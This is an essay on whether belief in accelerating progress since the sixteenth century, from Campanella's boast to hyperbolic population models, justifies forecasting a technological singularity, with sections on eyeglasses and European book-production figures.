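# Belief in accelerating progress since the sixteenth century, and whether past waves of technology justify expecting a singularity

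## What it means for progress to accelerate

Accelerating progress is the idea that discoveries, inventions, and the changes they bring to work and life come faster over time. Europeans have expressed this idea since at least the early age of printing. Today people also use it to support forecasts of a technological singularity, a point at which technology changes so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before. Forecasters often reason that because earlier waves of technology made the world change faster, a later one may make it change so fast that it becomes unrecognizable.

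People in very different centuries have claimed that change was faster than ever. Around 1600, a speaker in Campanella's *The City of the Sun* marvelled that his age had packed more history into 100 years than the world had seen in the previous 4,000. *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), by the American historian Henry Adams, based a law of history on coal output that doubled every ten years. A present-day version on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in AI, is that the last 200 years have had more technological revolutions than the previous 20,000. These claims don't by themselves show that progress has been accelerating for four centuries, because, depending on what "faster" means, all three could be true even if the rate of growth hardly changed in that time.

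### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that progress is speeding up may have any of these in mind:

- There are new things. One dated invention proves this, and a world with a single invention per century would satisfy it.
- The present surpasses the ancients. This compares two levels. It holds after any net gain, however slow, and would still hold if progress had stopped a generation ago.
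- Each year brings more changes than the year before, say eleven inventions after last year's ten.
- The growth rate itself is rising. Each year's addition, taken as a percentage of what already exists, gets larger: 1%, later 2%, later 3%.

Progress accelerates, in the sense that bears on a singularity, only if its growth rate rises. The claim most easily mistaken for this is that more changes happen each year. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) distinguishes absolute growth, the change in a quantity, from relative growth, the percentage change. A rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 3 in absolute terms, but a rise from 2 to 4 in relative terms. Economists normally use "growth rate" to mean relative growth.

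Writers on the singularity are less consistent. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists "accelerating change" as a label for both exponential growth and anything faster. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so it accelerates in the absolute sense but not in the relative one.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Three quantities start at 100 and at first grow by about 2 a year. The first keeps adding 2 a year (linear growth). The second keeps growing by 2% a year (exponential growth). The third's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size, which is the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth. The table gives each quantity's size, with its growth rate at that moment in brackets.

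| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (2.0%) | 100 (2.0%) | 100 (2.0%) |
| 10 | 120 (1.7%) | 122 (2.0%) | 125 (2.5%) |
| 20 | 140 (1.4%) | 149 (2.0%) | 167 (3.3%) |
| 30 | 160 (1.3%) | 181 (2.0%) | 250 (5.0%) |
| 40 | 180 (1.1%) | 221 (2.0%) | 500 (10%) |
| 49 | 198 (1.0%) | 264 (2.0%) | 5,000 (100%) |
| 50 | 200 (1.0%) | 269 (2.0%) | infinite |

The three kinds of growth are hard to tell apart for the first ten years. When the historical data are rough, a decade or two of growth is little evidence of which kind it is.

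The quantity in the exponential column grows by 2 in its first year. By year 35 it has doubled to 200 and grows by 4 a year, and by year 100 it has reached about 725 and grows by more than 14 a year. People alive in year 100 would see seven times as much change in a year as people in year 0 did, and they could rightly say that no earlier age had seen so much. But the growth rate would still be 2% and the doubling time still 35 years. This growth is not explosive either, since Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing at 2% a year needs almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

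This explains much of why Campanella's boast could recur. If a quantity doubles every century, each century adds as much as all earlier time. At a steady 2% a year, the latest century accounts for about 86% of everything ever added. Under such exponential growth the boast is true in 1600, 1900 and 2026, so its truth on the later dates is no evidence that the growth rate has risen.

However, a quantity that doubled every century for 4,000 years would have grown about a trillionfold, and no human population has done that. So if the claim holds for something like population, the growth rate must have been lower at some time in the past. We can't tell from this arithmetic when the rate rose, whether it rose once or many times, or whether it is rising now. The argument also requires a measured quantity, and most people who made such claims had only an impression, probably coloured by recency bias,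 the tendency to remember and record more of the recent past than of the distant past.

### Why one curve reaches infinity and the other does not

Write N for the size of a population and C for a constant. Simple hyperbolic growth obeys

dN/dt = N²/C

Divide both sides by N and the growth rate comes out as N/C, so twice the people means twice the percentage rate. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, solves the equation by looking at 1/N instead of N:

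d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N²) × dN/dt = −1/C

The right-hand side is a constant, so 1/N falls in a straight line. A line that falls steadily from a positive value must hit zero on some definite date. Call that date T. Then

1/N = (T − t)/C, and so N = C/(T − t)

As t approaches T, 1/N goes to zero and N goes to infinity. In the table, where C is 5,000, 1/N starts at 0.01, falls by 0.0002 a year and reaches zero in year 50.

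A quantity N grows exponentially when dN/dt = rN, where the rate r is constant. The solution is N = N₀eʳᵗ, where N₀ is the starting size, so N is finite at every finite t. Its inverse, 1/N, shrinks by the same percentage each year, so it approaches zero but never reaches it.

Doubling times show the same contrast without calculus. The hyperbolic quantity in the table first doubles after 25 years, then after another 12.5, then after another 6.25. Each doubling takes half of what remains of the 50 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. The exponential quantity doubles every 35 years, so infinitely many doublings would take forever.

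Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot drew this contrast in *Doomsday* (1960), when they fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. Their curve went to infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years, and they jokingly named Friday 13 November as the day. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) stresses that they did not expect an infinite population. Their formula gives more than 45 billion people for 2023, while the World Bank's figure, which Yakovenko uses, is about 8.06 billion.

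Sources disagree about when population left the curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* dates the start of the divergence to within a few years of 1960, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts it around 1993. In Yakovenko's fit, which reaches infinity slightly later, the data depart from the curve after 2000. He now expects population to peak around 2030. Population growth slowed instead of continuing toward infinity, so an infinity in a formula guarantees only that the formula will fail by a certain date.

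### Between steady growth and infinity

The two equations belong to a family. Let A stand for the level of technology or knowledge, and suppose that it grows as

dA/dt = kAʳ

where k is a positive constant and r is now an exponent that measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, even slightly, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists call the exponential case a "knife-edge", as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes, because it needs r to take one exact value.

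Many economists have concluded from this that steady growth is the normal outcome and a singularity the exception, although it might suggest the reverse. Sandberg describes models whose makers chose equations that exclude explosive growth because they considered infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. He replies that a model need not hold for all time to be useful. An equation that would eventually give infinity may still describe growth well until something it leaves out takes over. That seems right, and population is a fair example, but it also weakens the forecast of a singularity. A good fit to past data doesn't ensure that the equation will hold just before the infinite date, which is the period the forecast is about.

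A quantity's growth rate can also keep rising without the quantity reaching infinity in a finite time. If dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate, log A, rises without limit, but A is finite at every date. This is doubly exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate grows exponentially. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who did much to popularise the singularity, thought that long-run data showed this pattern. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

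Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* adds the possibility that the growth rate rises once and then stays at its new level. Its example is the Industrial Revolution, which took world growth from near zero to somewhat over 2% a year. The paper distinguishes this from a growth rate that rises forever and from growth so fast that output becomes infinite in finite time. People who live through a one-off rise experience real acceleration. Their grandchildren, living at the new steady rate, see more change each year than their grandparents did and can easily believe that the acceleration is continuing.

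### The senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For growth curves, this is usually a point at which the formula gives infinity, but not always. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette give an equation whose solution stays finite at the critical date while its growth rate becomes infinite, so the curve turns vertical at a finite height.

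The historical sense of "singularity" goes back to Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

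Later writers have relied heavily on this one sentence. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, says that von Neumann forecast the arrival of a singularity. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), says that Ulam was paraphrasing von Neumann. Ulam's published account is vaguer than either. He reported the subject of a conversation and did not attribute the phrase to one speaker. He gave no date for the singularity, included no growth curve, did not mention intelligent machines, and wrote only of the appearance of approaching a singularity. He was also working from memory and to a deadline. In a letter to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) called his first draft hasty and uncorrected, though he had time to revise it.

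Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" may be a mathematicians' joke, or he may have meant it precisely. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. The hyperbola above has a milder kind of singularity, called a pole, where the function goes to infinity. If Ulam chose "essential" with care, the phrase suggests unpredictability more than endless growth. Eden traces the modern term to black holes, whose event horizon hides whatever lies beyond it. That explanation fits later usage better than it fits Ulam's wording.

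In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann himself wrote that an "accelerating industrial revolution" had run into an absolute limit. This was a limit on safety, not on technological progress, and it arose because the industrial world had run out of the geographical and political room that had allowed it to keep expanding. His worry that technology was outgrowing the planet is quite different from the idea that progress follows a curve to infinity.

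In the obituary, Ulam also recalled that von Neumann used his huge knowledge of history to predict events by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were strikingly good. After the war, he thought a new calamity was extremely likely to happen almost immediately, but it did not.

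Since then, "singularity" has gained more meanings. Sandberg counts nine and finds three main clusters: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. Vinge's singularity is mostly the horizon, a point where "our old models must be discarded". The nine also include literally infinite progress, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible. He complains that critics still dismiss every kind of singularity as unphysical because infinite progress is. His complaint is fair, but the confusion also helps believers, since a date computed from a hyperbola can make a claim about upheaval in human life seem more precise than it is.

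### From past waves to a singularity

The argument is that past waves of technology sped up progress, so we should expect a singularity. It has four steps.

1. The speed-up was real. Some growth rate rose, and not just the impression of change or the yearly count of novelties.
2. The speed-up formed one trend, as opposed to several separate jumps with separate causes.
3. The trend continues, now and for long enough to matter.
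4. The trend ends in a break, after which human affairs cannot go on as before.

If past progress does not justify expecting a singularity, one could still happen. An intelligence explosion could be a reason to expect one even if history showed no trend.

A quantity can pass one of these steps and fail another. World population passes the first, since its growth rate did rise over the long run. The same data are ambiguous about whether there was a single trend. Von Foerster and his colleagues drew one hyperbola through two thousand years, whereas Yakovenko finds a slower curve up to about 1700 and a much steeper one afterwards, and he attributes the switch to industry and fossil fuels. Population fails the test of continuation because the acceleration did not last. Thorstad uses this case to argue that a forecaster must show more than rapid growth today. The high rate must persist while the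 quantity grows by many orders of magnitude, and rapid growth often slows long before that.

Arguments for a singularity tend to give the least support to the claim that a continuing trend will lead to a break. According to Eden, an author usually draws an upward-bending curve, projects it forward and announces a discontinuity where it becomes steep. But a steep curve need not contain a break. An exponential looks the same at every point once the vertical scale is adjusted, so where it seems to take off depends on the scale of the drawing. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose work Eden discusses, accepts that change has accelerated from galaxies through living things to machines, and even that superhuman minds may come next, but he sees no reason to rank that step above the earlier ones.

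## Eyeglasses, printing and the compass: what Europeans claimed from 1306 to 1623

Europeans predicted endless invention well before they said that invention was speeding up. On 23 February 1306 the Dominican friar Giordano da Pisa told a congregation in Florence that people had not yet found all the arts, that nobody would ever see an end of finding them, and that someone could find a new one every day. His example was the art of making eyeglasses. He said that it was less than twenty years old and that he had talked with the man who first practised it.

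*Spectacles*, on Oxford University's teaching site Cabinet, dates the sermon to 1306, while Baldanzi and Farini (2024), in *Firenze e la storia degli occhiali*, give 1305. The dates probably differ because Florentines began their year on 25 March, so a February that they called 1305 belongs to 1306 in modern reckoning. Listeners wrote down Giordano's sermons as he preached, and in the Italian text that Baldanzi and Farini print, the note-taker breaks in to report that "the lector", meaning Giordano, had seen the inventor.

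Giordano's date for the invention fits other evidence fairly well. In April 1300 Venice forbade glassworkers to pass off common glass as crystal in goods that included spectacle lenses, so craftsmen there must already have been making such lenses. Nobody knows who invented spectacles.

Giordano made the first of the four claims that people confuse with one another: that there are new things. He also predicted that they would keep coming, but he did not say how quickly. When he said that someone could find a new art every day, he meant that the supply was unlimited, so he would be right even if people found only one new art per century forever. Later writers compared their own age with that of the Greeks and Romans almost by reflex, but he did not.

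### Equal to the ancients, or better

Many educated people in the sixteenth century believed that nobody could match the achievements of the Greeks and Romans, and some concluded that humanity had been degenerating ever since. Writers who praised printing, gunpowder and the compass were often answering this belief. They only had to show that their own age had something the ancients had lacked, so how quickly it had arrived did not matter to their argument.

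The Italian humanist Polydore Vergil published *De inventoribus rerum* (On the Inventors of Things) in 1499. It catalogues who first invented what, and most of the inventors it names are ancient. Vergil remarked that one man could print in a day what several people could hardly write in a year. His remark presents printing as a remarkable novelty, but it concerns the speed of copying, not whether inventions were arriving faster.

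Other writers made the comparison with antiquity openly. In Rabelais's *Pantagruel* (1532), the giant Gargantua writes to his son that neither Plato's age nor Cicero's had such facilities for study as the present. The physician and mathematician Girolamo Cardano wrote in *De subtilitate* (1550) that antiquity had nothing equal to the compass, printing and gunpowder. But he thought the other inventions of his time, though wonderful, mostly developed ancient arts. Both writers were comparing levels, the second of the four claims.

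Guillaume Postel, a French scholar who collected manuscripts in the East, came closer to making a claim about growth. He wrote in 1541 that the ages are always progressing and that people add to knowledge every day. He thought only a catastrophe, such as a war or plague that destroyed the books, could stop this progress. Postel did not say whether the daily additions were getting larger, so linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth would all fit his description.

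In his *Methodus* (1566), a guide to the study of history, the French jurist Jean Bodin rejected the idea of a golden age. He reasoned that nature's powers are always the same, so nature could not have once produced a superior kind of human being and then lost the ability. He thought that if people could compare the so-called golden age with their own, it would seem iron to them. He argued that the moderns had improved on ancient geography and astronomy, and that the compass had opened the whole earth to trade and made it almost a single state. Printing alone, he thought, equalled anything the ancients had achieved.

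Bodin also thought that arts and letters repeatedly rise, flourish, languish and die. In his account, a long fallow period followed Rome, and then came a revival as productive as any earlier age. Through these swings he saw a gradual ascent, from people who lived like wild beasts to the manners of his own day. The growth rate could have been rising throughout, but Bodin never claimed that the upswings were getting steeper or closer together, and he made no forecast. The patterns he looked for in dates were mystic numbers, and he was pleased to find that the Roman republic had lasted 729 years, which is nine cubed.

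Petrus Ramus, a French logician and contemporary of Bodin, did compare the pace of learning in different periods. In the preface to a mathematical work printed in 1569, he declared that one century had produced more learned men and learned works than the previous fourteen. This was more than thirty years before Campanella's better-known line. Fourteen centuries back from the start of Ramus's hundred years is about AD 70, so his comparison leaves out Plato, Aristotle and Cicero but includes the whole of what scholars like him regarded as a long slump. Any brisk recovery would look fast after that. His remark is good evidence that learning seemed to be recovering quickly, but it leaves open whether learning was moving any faster than it had in Greece.

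### Le Roy's forecast of decline

Much the same evidence led Louis Le Roy, who had translated Plato and Aristotle into French, to fear a collapse. He described this fear in his history of civilisations, published in the 1570s. Robert Ashley's English version, *Of the interchangeable course, or variety of things in the whole world*, followed in 1594.

Le Roy thought his age equal to the most illustrious of the past, and in some respects superior. He believed Europeans had recovered almost all the ancient arts after a loss of about 1,200 years, and that they now knew the whole world and could trade across it as if they lived in one city. He ranked printing and the compass highest among the new inventions. He would have ranked gunnery third, but its purpose seemed to be the ruin of the human race.

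But he also believed that all human things go through beginning, progress, perfection, corruption and end. The Egyptians, Assyrians, Persians, Greeks, Romans and Saracens had each risen and fallen, so the excellence of his own age alarmed him. He imagined strange peoples overrunning Europe as the Goths and Huns had done, destroying its cities and burning its libraries, followed by famine, plague, war and a return to chaos.

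Le Roy inferred the future from past waves, as people who argue for a singularity do, but he reached the opposite conclusion. He had about half a dozen cases, and by his account each had peaked and then declined. On that evidence decline was the natural forecast, but he could not know whether printing had changed the odds by making libraries harder to destroy. A forecaster today who extrapolates from a handful of earlier technological waves has a similar problem.

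Le Roy did not accept his own conclusion. He wrote that divine providence stands above natural causes and might spare the modern age, so people should hand on what they had learned and add to it. The full English title also says that readers should enlarge the learning of the ancients with their own inventions rather than only translate, explain and abridge it. He considered knowledge inexhaustible and thought nature could still produce minds as good as Plato's. This is close to Giordano's view, and like Giordano, he did not claim that discovery was getting faster.

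### Nineteen plates of "new" discoveries

Johannes Stradanus, a Flemish-born painter who worked for the Medici in Florence, made the case for the moderns in pictures. He and his patron Luigi Alamanni, a Florentine man of letters, designed *Nova Reperta* (New Discoveries), a title page and 19 engravings that Philips Galle published in Antwerp.

Scholars disagree about the date of the series. Virginia Postrel, in Works in Progress' *The book of discoveries*, gives 1588. Markey, Karr Schmidt and Reitzig, writing for the Newberry Library in Chicago, say the late 1580s, and Cooper Hewitt, the Smithsonian's design museum, says 1591. Watson (1949), in *New Discoveries of the Middle Ages*, says only that it dates from the last decade of the century. Cabinet prefers about 1600, and argues that the series must predate 1608 because the plate on eyeglasses shows no telescope. Hotson (2018), in *Eyeglasses*,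 infers from the same absence that the prints appeared at the very start of the seventeenth century, but a picture made in 1588 would not show a telescope either. The first record of Stradanus and Alamanni working together is from 1587, which fits the earlier dates. Galle's family kept issuing new editions, including one in 1600, which may explain the later dates.

The 19 subjects, in order, are:

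- America, the compass, gunpowder, printing and the mechanical clock
- guaiacum (a wood used against syphilis), distillation, silkworms, the stirrup and the water mill
- the windmill, olive oil, sugar, oil paint and eyeglasses
- a method of finding longitude, the polishing of armour, the astrolabe and copper engraving

Plate 15, on eyeglasses, shows a spectacle-seller's shop at the edge of a market square. An elderly man tries on ready-made pairs from a tray until he finds one that helps. Around him, a scholar reads a letter, a bookseller does his accounts and a cobbler prepares leather. In the background, a dog leads a blind man across the square. Eyeglasses were by then about 300 years old, and the plate shows selling them as an everyday trade.

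Cooper Hewitt explains that "new" here meant later than antiquity, so an invention could be many centuries old and still qualify. Markey and colleagues point out that silkworms came from China, that people outside Europe had developed the compass long before the Renaissance, and that movable type in the East dated back to about the year 1000. But they count eyeglasses as a true European invention from after antiquity.

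Other plates were wrong. Watson reports that, according to the caption to the water mill, anyone who thinks the ancients had such mills is "totally mistaken". The Roman architect Vitruvius described one in the first century BC. The longitude method, which relied on the way a compass needle deviates from true north, did not work. The compass plate honours Flavius of Amalfi, who probably never existed. Watson traces him to a misreading of the historian Flavio Biondo, who had written about Amalfi's connection with the compass and whom later authors mistook for the inventor.

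Eyeglasses also acquired a fictitious inventor. In 1684 the Florentine historian Leopoldo Del Migliore credited them to Salvino degli Armati, quoting an epitaph from a tomb that had disappeared. When Baldanzi and Farini questioned ChatGPT in July 2023, it still named Salvino. Such mistakes matter for milestone lists, the dated lists of inventions that later writers have used to argue that the gaps between great events are shrinking. A list compiled from early modern sources would include several wrong names and dates.

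*Nova Reperta* makes the first two claims, novelty and superiority to the ancients. It could hardly make a claim about speed, because it sets many centuries of invention side by side without dates. Europeans had reached America and begun to use guaiacum within the previous hundred years or so, but the prints show both alongside the much older stirrup and windmill. The remarks about acceleration come from modern commentators. In 1949, Watson placed the prints just before a "rapid acceleration in the rate of scientific invention", and Cooper Hewitt's recent essay describes innovation today as proceeding at an unprecedented rate, but neither offers a measurement.

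### Campanella's hundred years

Tommaso Campanella, a Dominican friar from Calabria, did write about speed. He wrote *The City of the Sun* in 1602, shortly after being sentenced to life in prison for his alleged part in a revolt against Spanish rule. The book is a dialogue in which a Genoese sea captain describes an ideal city to a Knight Hospitaller. Readers shared it in manuscript until a Latin edition appeared in Frankfurt in 1623.

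His line about the century differs between versions. *Un fiume piccolissimo di quel mare immenso* (De Lucca, 2017) quotes the 1602 Italian text in translation. There, the captain reports that the people of the city deduce from astrology and the prophets that the present century has produced more history in a hundred years than the world did in the previous four thousand, and more books than in the previous five thousand. They also regard the compass, the printing press and the arquebus, an early firearm, as signs that the world will soon unite. In the English translation of 1885, the knight repeats the boast, attributing it to "our astrologers", and the claim about books is missing. The captain replies that God gives all in His good time, and adds drily that the astrologers "astrologize too much."

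The evidence that this reply expresses Campanella's own scepticism is weak. In the Italian text that *Civitas Solis* (2019) prints alongside the 1885 English, the reply does not appear, and the captain keeps talking about the stars, with interruptions, until he has to leave for his ship. According to De Lucca, Campanella's main changes for the Latin editions were additions about astrology, which would be odd if he had come to think there was too much of it. The translator may have cut a long and difficult passage short.

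In the Italian version astrology is what explains the speed. Jupiter and Saturn meet in the sky about every twenty years, and astrologers called this a great conjunction. They sorted the twelve signs of the zodiac into four groups of three, known as triplicities. Successive conjunctions stay mostly in one group for about two centuries, then move to the next. The captain's account, in *Civitas Solis*, runs as follows:

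1. While great conjunctions were taking place in Cancer, and Mercury's orbit was suitably placed, the Moon and Mars favoured new navigation, new kingdoms and new weapons. This is why people invented the compass, the press and the gun.
2. The conjunctions are now returning to the first triplicity, after the appearance of a new star in Cassiopeia. (Astronomers had seen this star, a supernova, in 1572.)
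3. A great new monarchy will therefore follow, with new prophets and a reform of laws and arts. It will uproot and clear the ground first, and build and plant afterwards.

In this theory, the pace of history depends on the positions of the planets, so it can change again when they move. The theory lacks the mechanism in the growth equations behind a singularity, where one invention leads to another.

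Campanella was more interested in where the new inventions were leading. He wanted a universal monarchy that would bring the world under one law, and he took the crowded century as a sign that this unification was close. In advice to the princes of Italy in the 1590s, as De Lucca relates, he had called the compass and the arquebus marvellous instruments that God had inspired, the compass to get Spain's ships across the ocean and the arquebus to hold off the "barbarians".

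Campanella doesn't seem to have pictured an endless stream of discoveries either. His captain says that the people of the city have found the art of flying, the only one the world still lacks, and are waiting for an eyeglass that will show hidden stars and an ear-trumpet for hearing the music of the planets. He talks as if the list of arts were nearly complete, whereas Giordano thought it had no end. The telescope appeared before the book was printed. According to Cabinet, two Dutchmen applied separately for a patent on it in October 1608.

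The captain's examples do not fit his hundred years very well. Italian sailors were using a floating magnet by the twelfth century, according to Watson. Gutenberg printed his Bible in about 1454, and European armies had guns before that. Earlier in the same book, the captain learns that the Chinese invented cannon and typography before Europeans knew of them. Much of the European use of these inventions did come in the sixteenth century, including the conquest of Mexico, the first voyage around the world, and the printing of a great many books.

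Historians can check only the claim about books, which may well be right. Nobody can count "history", and recency bias alone would have made the sixteenth century seem crowded with events.

### Luther and the shortening of time

Martin Luther said in his table talk, the dinner conversation that his guests wrote down, that God would shorten the last days for the sake of the chosen. He said the world was hurrying towards those days, since almost all of the new century had been pressed into a single decade. *Modernity and the Planes of Historicity* (Koselleck, 1981) identifies this as the decade after the Diet of Worms, the imperial assembly of 1521 at which Luther refused to recant. During those years the western Church split, German peasants revolted and, in 1529, the Turks besieged Vienna. Luther often said that the end would come the following year, or even in the current one.

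Political and religious events were piling up, and Luther believed this was because God was cutting time short. His claim is about speed but doesn't involve inventions, and Koselleck contrasts it with later ideas of acceleration.

Still, Luther's remark resembles a singularity forecast more closely than anything else from this period, because it describes change speeding up towards a break that is not far off. But a forecaster who fits a hyperbola to past growth calculates the date from it, whereas Luther believed that God had already settled the end and kept the date hidden, and that the rush of events only showed it was near. He proposed no growth rate that could be wrong, but the end did not come in any of the years he named.

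### How common claims of acceleration were

Luther, Ramus and Campanella each compared a short recent period with a longer one. Dividing the longer period by the shorter gives the rise in average pace implied by each comparison.

| Who, and about when | What was crowded together | Recent period | Period it matched or beat | Implied rise in average pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luther, 1530 | Events | 10 years | Almost 100 years | Nearly 10 times |
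| Ramus, 1569 | Learned men and works | 100 years | 1,400 years | More than 14 times |
| Campanella, 1602 | History | 100 years | 4,000 years | More than 40 times |
| Campanella, 1602 | Books | 100 years | 5,000 years | More than 50 times |

The figures are rhetorical, and nobody had counted anything. Even taken literally, they compare amounts per year, which is the third of the four claims. None of the three men said that the growth rate was rising, and they had neither the statistics nor the vocabulary to say so.

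Campanella's remark about books comes closest to describing accelerating progress. If it is true, the growth rate of books must have risen at some point, since no stock of books could have doubled every century for 5,000 years. But a single jump in that rate when printing arrived would be enough to make the remark true.

None of the three expected the speed-up to continue indefinitely, either. Ramus was describing the past, Luther thought the world was about to end, and Campanella's captain believed the planets would determine the future.

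Only three of the eleven men discussed here made a claim about speed. The eleven are not a representative sample of Europeans, because historians have mostly picked out these texts while looking for early signs of a belief in progress, and have paid little attention to the many authors who had nothing to say on the subject. But if claims of acceleration had been common, that search should have found many of them, and it has found few. The usual boast was that the moderns had things the ancients had lacked, and even this was disputed. Bodin and Le Roy both felt obliged to explain that if the world were getting steadily worse, as old men in every age had complained, it would already have reached its lowest point.

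## What eyeglasses and printing changed, and how fast

Campanella claimed that a single century had produced more books than the previous five thousand years. Economic historians can now check this, and for Europe he was right by a wide margin. Yet real wages fell in most of the continent over the same period. The effect of eyeglasses is harder to judge, because nobody recorded how many people wore them or how much more work the wearers did.

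### From reading glasses to the telescope

The first eyeglasses had convex lenses, which help older people see close up. By the middle of the fourteenth century, well-off Italians seem to have found them unremarkable. The poet Petrarch complained that his sight failed after he turned sixty in 1364 and he had to resort to glasses. The storyteller Franco Sacchetti wrote of a Florentine official who, around 1358, had to put on his glasses to tell whether his shoes were his own.

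Ilardi (1976), in *Eyeglasses and Concave Lenses in Fifteenth-Century Florence and Milan*, published letters that describe the trade in much more detail. On 21 October 1462 the Duke of Milan, Francesco Sforza, told his ambassador in Florence to buy three dozen pairs, because people kept asking him for them and Florence was said to make the best in Italy. He wanted a dozen for the old, a dozen for the young and a dozen for people with ordinary sight. The ambassador sent them two weeks later and wrote that they had cost three ducats. In the same letter he complained that two loads of wine for the duchess had cost him about 19.

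In June 1466 the next duke ordered lenses graded by age, in five-year steps from 30 to 70, and two more strengths for the young. If he meant fifteen pairs for every age on his list, the order came to 200 pairs. Historians have found the names of at least 52 spectacle makers who worked in Florence between the early fifteenth century and the middle of the sixteenth.

These fine Florentine spectacles cost three ducats for three dozen pairs, so one pair cost a twelfth of a ducat, or roughly 3 grams of silver. Craftsmen in 18 European cities earned an average of 4.7 grams a day in the early sixteenth century, so even spectacles of this quality probably cost less than a craftsman earned in a day.

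The dozen pairs for the young matter most for the pace of invention, because young people with poor sight usually have trouble seeing far away and need concave lenses. Before Ilardi found these letters, historians thought concave lenses came into use about a century later. Even with his earlier date, some 160 years passed between the first convex spectacles and the first known concave ones. The Dutch telescope, which combined one lens of each kind, followed about 150 years later, in 1608. Discovery in this field was not obviously speeding up, though two gaps are too few to establish a trend and older concave lenses may yet turn up.

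### Did spectacles double a craftsman's working life?

In *The Wealth and Poverty of Nations* (1998), the American economic historian David Landes argued that spectacles changed the European economy by more than doubling the working lives of craftsmen who did fine work, such as scribes, toolmakers, weavers and metalworkers. Eyes begin to lose their close focus at around forty, when a craftsman has twenty years of experience and might work for another twenty. Landes added that spectacles encouraged people to make finer instruments.

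Landes's reasoning is sound but incomplete. Lenses would double the working life of a man who worked from twenty to sixty only if he could do nothing useful after forty without them, and many men did not live to sixty. Older masters could also supervise and leave the finest work to apprentices. Landes had no figures for how long craftsmen worked before and after spectacles arrived, or for how many owned a pair.

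The Milanese letters support him on one point, that lenses for every age from 30 to 70 were cheap and easy to get, at least in Florence. But the letters do not show craftsmen buying them. The known buyers were mostly courtiers, merchants' families and scholars, and Ilardi concludes that spectacles had become prestigious to wear at the Milanese court. The picture of a spectacle-seller's square in *Nova Reperta* includes a cobbler at work, but it dates from more than a century later. Spectacles probably lengthened many careers, but nobody can yet say by how much, or whether the gain was large enough to affect a whole city's output.

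### Counting the books

There are at least estimates of output for printing. *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) estimates how many books western Europe produced from the sixth century to the eighteenth, and finds average growth of about 1% a year. *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800*, by the Wikipedia contributor Tentotwo (2011), copies the paper's figures for each century. The growth rates in the last column follow from those figures.

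| Century | Books produced | Average yearly growth since the previous century |
|---|---|---|
| 12th | 0.8 million | 1.3% |
| 13th | 1.8 million | 0.8% |
| 14th | 2.7 million | 0.4% |
| 15th | 17.6 million (5.0 million by hand) | 1.9% |
| 16th | 217 million | 2.5% |
| 17th | 532 million | 0.9% |
| 18th | 984 million | 0.6% |

Western Europe produced about nine times as many books in the sixteenth century as in the previous thousand years. Campanella's captain claimed that the century had produced more books than the whole world had in the previous five thousand years. He would be wrong only if antiquity, Byzantium, the Islamic lands and East Asia had together produced nearly 200 million more, and nobody has a count for them.

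Printing raised European book production to a far higher level in about 150 years. The growth rate rose during that time, which is accelerating progress in the strict sense, but it then fell back to roughly its medieval pace. Output grew by less than 0.8% a year between the sixteenth century and the eighteenth, compared with an average of almost 0.7% between the sixth century and the fourteenth.

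AI Impacts is a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its study *Historic trends in book production* finds that the doubling time of book output fell from 104 years before the press to 43 years after it. But the 43-year figure includes the leap that followed the invention. From the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, output doubled about every 92 years.

All these numbers are rough. Buringh and Van Zanden estimated manuscript output from a sample of surviving manuscripts, with so many corrections that AI Impacts calls the results extremely non-robust. For printed books, they counted titles in library catalogues and multiplied by an assumed print run, which rose from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500 and 1,000 by 1800. They regarded the results as minimum figures, and they left out anything shorter than 50 pages, so most pamphlets are missing. Quillette's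 *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023) reports that editions lost without trace could bring the total for the fifteenth century to more than 20 million printed books, and Reason's *How Printing Presses Ignited the First Information Revolution* (2025) mentions estimates of up to 400 million for the sixteenth. Depending on which figures one combines, output rose between ninefold and twenty-threefold from the fifteenth century to the sixteenth.

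Contemporary accounts of the press's speed are less reliable. The Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner, whom Reason quotes, praised it in the mid-sixteenth century in almost the same words Polydore Vergil used in 1499, so he was probably repeating a commonplace. Their claim that a press could print in a day what several men could copy in a year would, if taken literally, imply a gain of many hundreds of times. AI Impacts cites one estimate that the labour needed per book fell by a factor of about 340, and another that productivity in bookmaking, measured by wages against book prices, rose twentyfold over two hundred years.

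### The price of a book

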